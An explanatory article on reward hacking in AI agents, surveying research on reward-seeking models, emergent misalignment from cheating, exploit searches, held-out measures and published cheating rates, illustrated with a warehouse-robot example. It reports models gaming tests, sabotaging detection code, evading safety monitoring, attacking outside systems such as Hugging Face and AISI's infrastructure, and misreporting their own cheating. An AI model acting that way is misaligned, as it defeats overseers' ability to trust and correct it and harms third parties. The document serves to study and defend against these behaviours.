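In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alexander Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's habits and aims but doesn't necessarily become one of those aims. The CoinRun agent fits this description, since it gave up its reward to keep running right.

Byrnes points out that people sometimes change what their brains will reward, as well as refusing a tempting drug. For example, some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

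The claim leaves open whether an agent could learn to pursue reward, and people often confuse that question with whether the agent hacks its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two. A *reward-seeking* model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. A model can hack its reward with or without such reasoning, so all four combinations are possible:

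| | Reasons about what earns reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacks the reward** | Fakes a programming test because it expects this to score well | Circles a lagoon in a boat-racing game |
| **Behaves as intended** | Leaves the test alone because a grader would probably notice | Solves the programming task |

The bottom row is the difficult one for designers. Both models write honest code, but one would stop doing so if it came to believe nobody was checking.

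### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, developed a way to tell such models apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. The researchers measure this dependence by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

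Reading the model's written reasoning would be easier but less reliable. In tests, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

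The researchers instead trained the models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For a harmless example, they used two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a loop and a shorter form called a comprehension. The method has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
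3. Train the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the result is

R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't)

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences have to conflict because in early trials, when the researchers changed only one party's preference, the models inferred that everyone else probably shared it. A model that switched to comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

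The first test of the method used three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, each trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which group each copy had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader across 14 sets of programming tasks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap between how often the models sided with each stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

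A more serious test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would score well. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent might miss this and conclude that the version was fairly honest. The documents also brought up honesty in general, which probably lowered all four rates somewhat, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

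Training a model to reward hack had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to do this shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

These results apply to programming tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and they may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this result doesn't show what made o3 more sensitive to graders, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking in every model.

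Turner was therefore right that designers can't assume an agent pursues reward, but they also can't assume that it doesn't, at least when the agent is a language model that knows how developers train it.

### When cheating spreads

Two experiments at Anthropic suggest that an agent that learns to cheat on programming tests can learn something much broader than that one trick.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers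 asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model from the company's large Opus class on 80 real environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model a plausible example of what a normal training run might produce if the company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

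The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, took harmful actions to get a high score. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems without permission to find the answers to a test. It would also interfere with the program that calculated its reward, give dangerous advice when a grader seemed to favour it, and repeatedly try to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. In one simulation, it carried out an attack after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

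Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was in view and misbehaving offered no obvious reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They concluded that ordinary behavioural tests could easily miss what was wrong with it.

Hacker-Opus was in some ways less alarming than the 2025 model, which did sabotage research. The difference is hard to explain because the experiments used different models and environments. Both show that cheating can spread well beyond the tasks that rewarded it, but they don't show that it has to take a particular form when it spreads.

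### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic based some of its simulations on real events, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the public versions were more restricted.

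This account explains what the models were looking for, but not which part of their training made them willing to mount an attack to find it. The reduced safeguards made the attack easier but didn't give the models a reason for it. Hacker-Opus's behaviour makes reward hacking during training a plausible cause, though the Anthropic researchers call even that conclusion tentative. OpenAI could test it directly by comparing saved versions of its models from before and after they learned to cheat.

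### Why some habits take over

Such comparisons would be more useful if developers could predict which habits training will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can look for the pressure behind a misaligned trait and remove it. The researchers hope measurements will help settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

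The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes such predictions with a simple formula borrowed from population genetics. The formula applies to a common training method that samples a group of attempts at a task and scores each one relative to the others. In the formula, p is the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and g is that behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within the group.

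Scores within a group average zero, so attempts with the behaviour score g(1 − p) on average and the rest score −gp. Training strengthens each kind of attempt in proportion to how common it is and how well it scores. The behaviour therefore gains κη × p × g(1 − p) per batch, where κη is a constant that depends on the training method, and the alternatives lose the same amount. The difference between these changes is the change in the behaviour's log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)):

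dL/dt ≈ 2κηg p(1 − p)

Growth is slow when a behaviour is rare, because training seldom sees it. If 2κηg is 0.1, the time a behaviour takes to appear in half of all attempts depends heavily on where it starts:

| Starting share of attempts | Batches until it reaches half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 130 |
| 1% | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 10,100 |

The growth is also uneven. A habit of rescanning parcels that starts in 1 per cent of attempts would reach only about 2 per cent after 500 batches and 16 per cent after 1,000, then pass 50 per cent within about another 80 batches. A designer who checked the robot at batch 500 would see almost no sign of trouble.

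Beam fitted the constant to a single training run and used it to predict the change in other runs. Starting share and advantage together predicted this more accurately than starting share alone. Under the formula, if two habits have the same average advantage, the more common one gains strength faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" of this sort. Developers can therefore influence the result before reinforcement learning begins by making bad habits rare and good ones common.

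The same reasoning suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to take over first when an agent trains on more kinds of task. Suppose each kind has its own useful habit, which starts in 10 per cent of attempts and takes 130 batches of that kind of task to learn. The agent then needs about 1,300 batches to learn all the habits if there are 10 kinds of task, and about 13,000 if there are 100. Reasoning about the grader helps with every kind of task, so the number of kinds doesn't affect how long it takes to learn. If it starts in only 0.1 per cent of attempts and has the same advantage, the agent needs about 10,100 batches to learn it. Reward-seeking therefore takes over before the separate habits when there are 100 kinds of task, but not when there are 10.

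This calculation ignores how the habits compete, but it is consistent with the main idea of *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training selects for reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make up for a very low starting probability. If this is right, varying the tasks, which is the usual fix for the CoinRun problem, teaches an agent not to rely on the position of a coin but may also encourage it to seek reward, which all the tasks share.

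Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an agent could plausibly learn to seek reward because that goal is simple and needs no unnecessary reasoning steps, and that the same is true of several related goals. For example, an agent might aim for a high score on the current task, or for whatever makes developers keep using it. Agents with these different goals could behave identically in training and very differently once the scoring stops.

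### Changing what a hack teaches

The most direct remedy would be to remove all opportunities to cheat, but developers may not find them all. They can also try to change what the agent learns when it does cheat.

*Inoculation prompting* aims to reduce unwanted behaviour by requesting it during training. If some training examples cheat on programming tests, developers add an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the prompt, then leave it out after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training models to imitate flawed examples in four settings. In one, the correct answer to every mathematics problem matched the user's guess, so a model could learn to agree with users instead of checking their work. Across the four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skill.

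The proposed explanation is that a model which already cheats when told to doesn't have to change to fit the examples. Something similar happens when a model is trained on scores. If an instruction makes the model cheat and score 1 on all four attempts at a task, subtracting the average of 1 leaves every adjusted score at 0, and the model learns nothing from the update. Consistent with this explanation, instructions that produced more cheating before training tended to protect better against learning to cheat. Irrelevant instructions had a much smaller effect.

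MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method also works during reinforcement learning. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced the other misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. They interpret this to mean that a model that cheats against instructions learns to behave like someone who breaks rules, while a model that has permission does not.

Inoculation requires developers to know about the bad behaviour in advance so that they can ask for it. In some of Wichers and colleagues' tests, the method made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and in some cases longer training weakened its effect. Højmark and colleagues add that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Inoculation also leaves the cheating in the training data, so it is better suited to developers who can't fix the reward than to those who can.

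Penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT that avoids the penalty. When a detector flags an attempt, training changes only a designated set of extra parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. Deleting these parameters should also remove whatever the model learned from the flagged attempts.

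Deleting these parameters could also prevent hacks the detector had missed, presumably because the model had learned them in the same parameters. The experiments used only small models and simple detectors, so it isn't clear how well GRAFT would work on an agent that cheats in many unrelated ways.

### "Do not get caught"

Byrnes argues that such remedies don't solve a deeper problem. Nearly all rewards for AI systems are what he calls *behaviourist* rewards, which depend only on what an agent visibly does and what happens as a result. A penalty for lying then works like a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

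Suppose the warehouse penalises broken crates, but the camera that records them works only during the day. Two robots have learned different aims:

| Learned aim | Reward by day | Reward by night | Total reward | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep crates whole | 10 (plan A) | 10 (plan A) | 20 | 20 |
| Avoid recorded breakages | 10 (plan A) | 30 (plan B) | 40 | −60 |

Training favours the robot that breaks crates in the dark. If the designers repair the camera, both robots earn 20 and training no longer favours either. But a robot that has already learned to avoid recorded breakages earns no more by changing, and will go back to plan B the next time the camera fails.

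In Byrnes's main example, an AI in a laboratory seems cooperative while it waits for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power. He is mostly concerned with future systems that learn somewhat like brains do, but he thinks the argument applies equally to language models if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

Hacker-Opus's behaviour supports part of this argument, since it tried to evade monitoring when a reward was at stake and behaved well otherwise. But it showed no sign of pursuing power or looking beyond the current task, so it falls well short of the agent Byrnes describes.

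Some evidence also suggests that rewarding behaviour can teach good conduct broadly. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction. These models did better than models trained with the same amount of computation on more than 80 per cent of over 50 independent tests. This is encouraging for current systems, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, because a model that had learned to look good to graders would also do well on many such tests.

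### Too little fitting and too much

Byrnes describes why it is difficult to avoid these problems by stopping the agent's learning at the right moment. Training gradually shapes the agent's aims until they match the reward. If training stops too early, the agent keeps whatever rough aims it has picked up so far, but if the match becomes too close, it also learns to exploit the reward's mistakes.

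The warehouse robot can have both problems. Suppose it uses the original reward and its scanner is loose. If it stops learning after a few weeks of scanning parcels properly, it won't find out that rescanning a parcel earns extra reward, but it will also keep carrying parcels north after the designers move the table. If it keeps learning, it will adjust to the table's new position but may also discover the scanner trick. It would learn both the new position and the trick from rewards it didn't predict, and the reward value alone doesn't show which of these surprises it should ignore.

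Byrnes thinks that stopping all such learning at a fixed time is too crude, and considers pausing it only in certain situations. He suspects that human compassion works this way. People learn to recognise others' feelings when they are together, and don't unlearn this when they are alone, even though hurting someone far away may have no consequences for them. MCVL uses a related strategy, discarding experience that would make an agent behave worse by its current values.

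Selective learning makes an agent's aims depend on the order of its experiences. The agent must also extend its early ideas to new situations without feedback on whether it has done so correctly. A robot that learned to protect wooden crates and then stopped updating that aim would have to decide by itself whether to protect plastic ones too.

### Rewards that read the agent's internal state

Byrnes's more ambitious proposal is to make the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. He believes human brains already do this. A person who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes doesn't feel safe, because the thought of a nearby spider is still unpleasant. Guilt may work similarly, since people can feel bad about harm that nobody will ever discover.

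For the robot, such a reward might deduct 100 points whenever its planning included breaking five crates, whether or not a camera could see them. Plan B would then earn 30 − 100 = −70 both day and night, and training would stop favouring the robot that breaks crates in the dark. The idea resembles Everitt and colleagues' proposal to calculate reward from an agent's beliefs. It has the same difficulty, because somebody has to interpret an internal code that may change as the agent learns.

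Recent work suggests that some of what an agent has learned to pursue can be read from its internal activity. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire built *probes*, small programs that read a network's internal activity, to detect this signal as the model works. Højmark and colleagues describe related findings from Anthropic. A monitor of this kind found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

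Reading a signal is much easier than using it as a reward. Once a probe affects the score, training favours any way of planning the short cut that the probe doesn't detect. The robot could end up breaking crates without internal activity that looks like an intention to break them. It would then have learned to avoid detection in its thoughts as well as its actions, and the designers would have lost a useful source of evidence. Byrnes can reply that human social instincts survive a lifetime of learning in most people. But nobody knows in enough detail how the brain does this, and an artificial agent may search for loopholes much harder than a person does.

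The proposal also lacks a specification. Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't have all the answers and that even a good design would probably need adjusting by trial and error. Tests might mislead the designers, because the real world will always differ from the test environment. He gives the example of an AI that learns compassion for other AIs but remains indifferent to people.

Designers who distrust a probe as a reward could use it more cautiously as the detector in GRAFT. A flagged attempt would keep its score, so the agent would gain nothing directly by hiding the signal, and the designers would delete the parameters that had learned from the flagged attempts. They would still need to know that the probe is detecting the right thoughts, and they can check this only by comparing its readings with what the agent does.

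## Testing the reward and watching the agent in use

Designers can start collecting evidence about behaviour before they train the agent. The sanity checks described earlier find mistakes in a written reward, but many hacks depend on details of the building or computer where the agent will work, such as a scanner that isn't bolted down, so somebody has to search for those deliberately.

### Searching for exploits

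The most direct way to test a reward is to put a strong model in the environment and ask it to score well by any means. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes this method in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on two models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on programming tasks. In early experiments, its agents had cheated when asked to repair a bug in an old version of a program. One agent, told to fix the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read its source code for the fix. An agent that copies a published fix can pass every test without working out the repair.

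Xiaomi's engineers first removed obvious leaks by deleting build logs, leftover patches and the later entries in each project's version history, and by restricting network access. They then ran a "hack agent", guided by examples of earlier cheats, to look for ways around these measures. It found many routes that the engineers had never seen in training. They kept closing these routes and rerunning the agent until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

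A search like this rules out only what the searcher can find. In the warehouse, a search of 1,000 candidate plans would miss the scanner trick about nine times out of ten. The search should be at least as wide as any search the robot will run in use.

Asking a model to cheat also tests whether it can cheat, which may differ from whether it will cheat unasked. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems whose checkers had 26 kinds of flaw. In its paper *Investigating reward hacking*, two open models practised on 13 kinds of exploit and then faced 13 new ones. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35 per cent of them. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent. One model may therefore exploit a reward that another does not, so designers need to repeat the test whenever they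 change the model.

### Keeping a measure out of the reward

Designers also need a *held-out measure*, a measure of success that plays no part in training. If the reward rises while the held-out measure stalls or falls, the agent may be hacking. The choice of measure matters, as the robot's three plans show:

| Plan | Scans (rewarded) | Parcels on the table | Broken crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
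| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Counting parcels reveals plan C immediately but makes plan B look like an improvement, because deliveries rise from 3 to 5 when the robot starts breaking crates. Counting broken crates reveals plan B but not plan C.

For most real tasks, an exact held-out measure is difficult or impossible to obtain. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where it is easy. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The reward depends only on the test. A separate program, which the model never sees, checks the answer against the original problem. An attempt that passes the test but fails this check is a hack.

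Held-out tests are harder to interpret in ordinary programming. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may have been written to game the visible tests or may just have a bug, as both Khalifa and colleagues and EleutherAI point out. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried to detect cheating with hidden tests, with a language model that judged each attempt, and with a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A person or a model therefore has to read what the agent did as well as check its scores.

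A held-out measure also loses value with use. If the designers train ten robots and deploy the one with the best parcel count, they have begun to optimise the parcel count, and it becomes another proxy.

### Small cases with known answers

Designers benefit from testing the training method on a problem small enough that they know exactly what the agent should do. The AI Safety Gridworlds, where two early agents kept walking into the water, serve this purpose. Several of them have a reward that the agent sees and a score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want.

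In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models. In the absent supervisor grid, the visible reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score.

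In another grid, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, while the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before acting completed laps. The Qwen model earned more visible reward as well as a higher hidden score. A good hidden score can also be misleading. The same Qwen model scored well in a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off square for an object to collect.

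The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal out partly because a model that recognised the test might imitate safe behaviour. But a model that hasn't been given the goal can fail without exploiting anything. When they told the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the reasoning version scored without that instruction.

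The training experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare the same models before and after. They trained four smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. In the boat race, the two largest learned the back-and-forth loop, which earned about 22 points of visible reward but a hidden score near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the supervisor short cut but didn't prevent it. The models were good enough to find a rewarding trick almost at once, and then they stopped exploring.

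An agent can also get worse without any change to its network. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a language model makes three attempts at a task, reflects on the results and rewrites its instructions for the next round. In the boat race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with the correct behaviour and a hidden score of 20. After two rounds of reflection in which it saw only its reward, the hidden score had fallen to −10, the worst possible.

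This result needs to be interpreted with care. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent was not giving up safety to gain reward, and at least one of the three runs stayed safe. The feedback was also misleading, because it included the line "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even when the agent had done something dangerous.

A clearer hack appeared in an office version of the same task, where an agent could resolve a support ticket for 1 point or close it unresolved for 3. Gemini 3 Flash closed all ten tickets this way and earned 30 points, but its hidden score was −10. When it received a yes-or-no warning after each harmful step, it learned to resolve all ten. False alarms on half of the harmless steps reduced the hidden score by an average of 15 per cent across five gridworlds, and by 59 per cent in the supervisor grid. However, the warnings were based on the hidden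 score, which real designers don't have.

### Choosing a response during training

Once training begins, designers should plot the reward against the held-out measures and regularly read samples, especially the highest-scoring attempts. The samples also show what kind of fix is needed. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, locking the test file would have stopped the model that overwrote the test, but not the one that changed the target number to match a sum it could do.

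Their study also traced where a hack came from. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test, though about 1.2 per cent had done so by cheating. After this imitation training and further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated on more than 96 per cent of problems.

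They tried several responses on this model:

| Response | Cheating | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to alter the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for detected cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheats from the examples | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

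The strict instruction stopped the model from cheating, but also from solving anything. A designer who looked only at the middle column would miss this and think all five had worked.

The size of the penalty determines when the model gains by cheating. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a detected cheat 1 − p, where the researchers set the penalty p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the model's chance of solving a problem honestly is s, its average reward for trying honestly is s, so cheating earns more whenever s is below 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.25, the model does better by cheating on any problem it would solve honestly less than 75 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold drops to 25 per cent. Larger penalties worked better in the experiment, but even the largest left a reason to cheat on the hardest problems.

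Penalising an agent for behaviour that a monitor flags can teach it to hide that behaviour. The risk is small in this task because the agent can cheat only by editing a file in a way that a simple comparison will always detect, but few real tasks have such a reliable detector.

Repairing the environment is usually the best first step, since it removes both the opportunity to cheat and the reward for cheating. Khalifa and colleagues recommend putting the tests where the model can't edit them, though they didn't include this in their comparison. But a repair doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the arithmetic task, its cheating spread to ordinary programming problems, where the share of passing answers that relied on it rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Designers who find a well-established hack should therefore fix the environment, remove the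 cheats from any examples, and retrain from a version of the agent saved before the hack appeared.

*MiMo-V2.6* combines several of these responses. Before training, an auditing agent read four attempts at each programming task and judged whether each was correct. Comparing its judgments with the test results exposed tests that passed wrong solutions or failed correct ones. During training, engineers audited samples and used what they found to repair the environments. For most programming tasks, another agent compared groups of attempts and gave any attempt confirmed as cheating a reward of zero.

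Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the final run. This is a good result for training on that scale, but the figure excludes cheats that the graders missed. Grading of all kinds took 12.7 per cent of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget, or about $330,000, so close supervision is affordable.

### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

Sometimes designers have only the finished agent. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from how training changed its behaviour to the reward that would explain the change. The idea follows from the formula for a planner with a KL penalty, in which each plan's probability is its base probability multiplied by exp(R/β). Rearranging gives

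R(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + a constant

Training with β = 10 reduced the robot's use of plan A from 98 to 83 per cent of shifts. Its use of plan B rose from 1.9 to 12 per cent, and its use of plan C from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. Putting these shares into the formula shows that, compared with plan A, the reward is about 20 points higher for plan B and about 40 points higher for plan C. An auditor who had never seen the reward program would learn from this that the robot earns most by rescanning parcels.

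Language models have too many possible answers for this direct calculation, so the researchers trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several by the original model. The network's score for an answer serves as the reconstructed reward. They then split the score into features that people can interpret, such as padding or unnecessary caveats, and flagged those that contributed unusually heavily to the score in known examples of hacking.

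In tests on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward ranked answers much as the real one did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. Retraining the model with a penalty on the flagged features cut the share of harmless requests it refused from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, without making it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it is better at measuring a known problem than at discovering a new one. It reconstructs what training rewarded, so somebody still has to notice that this differs from what the designers wanted.

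### How often released models cheat

Outside organisations now publish cheating rates for released models. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test and keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8 per cent.

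Gray Swan counts some harmful side effects as cheating. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That resembles plan B more than plan C.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, and probed the testing software for the answer.

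In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so it had no honest solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The margin of error for 475 runs is about 3 percentage points either way, so the differences between the three OpenAI models may be due to chance if the other models had similar numbers of runs. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more.

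Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI relied on a second model to read the full record of each run. That monitor can miss cheating, so the true rates may be higher.

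### What a low rate shows

The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be chance. A company choosing an agent for tasks like Gray Swan's has good reason to prefer the model with the lower rate, and the result suggests that strong agents don't have to cheat often. But a low average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. An agent that cheats in 20 per cent of its attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 0.8 per cent, and a user whose work resembles that scenario would see the 20 per cent rate.

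The wording of a task can change how often a model appears to cheat. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, and the model did not use the program in any of five games. Some of what testers call cheating may therefore come from reading unclear rules differently. The result is reassuring about the model's willingness to follow clear rules, but users rarely define their terms this carefully.

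A capable agent may also behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a robot uses plan B whenever it believes nobody is checking, and recognises nine tests out of ten. It will use plan B in 10 per cent of tests but 100 per cent of the time in real use. Testers can look for this by running the same tasks with and without telling the agent that they are tests. If the agent cheats less when told, its ordinary test scores probably understate how often it cheats, since it may recognise some tests without being told. The late version of o3 and Anthropic's Hacker-Opus had a similar weakness, since their behaviour depended on what they expected to score well.

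Developers disagree about how much low cheating rates matter. In an exchange quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" agreed that rarely cheating is not the same as being aligned, but said Astra was in a real sense more aligned than the earlier Sol model. These points can both be true, because a falling rate is progress on the behaviour that testers measure, but testers can't tell from it what the agent would do with a larger reward or more access.

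Rates for single agents may not apply to agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six advanced models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record: 70 per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one.

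Operators should therefore mark a rejected cheat as wrong and remove it from the shared record. They should also test agents in the groups the agents will work in.

### Deciding whether the work is done

No test can prove that an agent is safe, so developers have to decide in advance which results would stop a release. They also need to know that the results are sound. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another organisation that tests AI models. AISI has people read the records of its own tests before it publishes capability results, but warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may make such checks difficult.

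Testing new versions after a failure raises the chance that a flawed one will pass by luck. Suppose each flawed version independently has a 20 per cent chance of passing the tests. If a developer tries five, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests for the final version only, and by finding out why a version failed before they train another.

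A reassuring conclusion that rests on an agent's limited capability needs review with each more capable model. The warehouse robot can't destroy more than five crates in a shift, so its designers can tolerate some uncertainty about its aims. If they give it a forklift, that argument no longer holds, even if all the earlier test results are still valid.

### A checklist for the warehouse

The designers can now test the robot under its original reward, with a loose scanner and crates in the short cut. If they test it with an empty aisle, plan B will look harmless.

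| When | Test | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Search 100,000 candidate plans in a simulator and replay the best | Hidden behind plan C | Exposed, with 50 points |
| Before training | Lock the scanner and search again | Exposed, with 30 points and five broken crates | No longer possible |
| During training | Compare scans with parcels on the table | Missed: 5 scans, 5 parcels | Exposed: 7 scans, no parcels |
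| During training | Count whole crates after every shift | Exposed: 5 broken | Missed |
| In use | Repeat both counts without notice, by day and by night | Exposed, even if the robot breaks crates only in the dark | Exposed |
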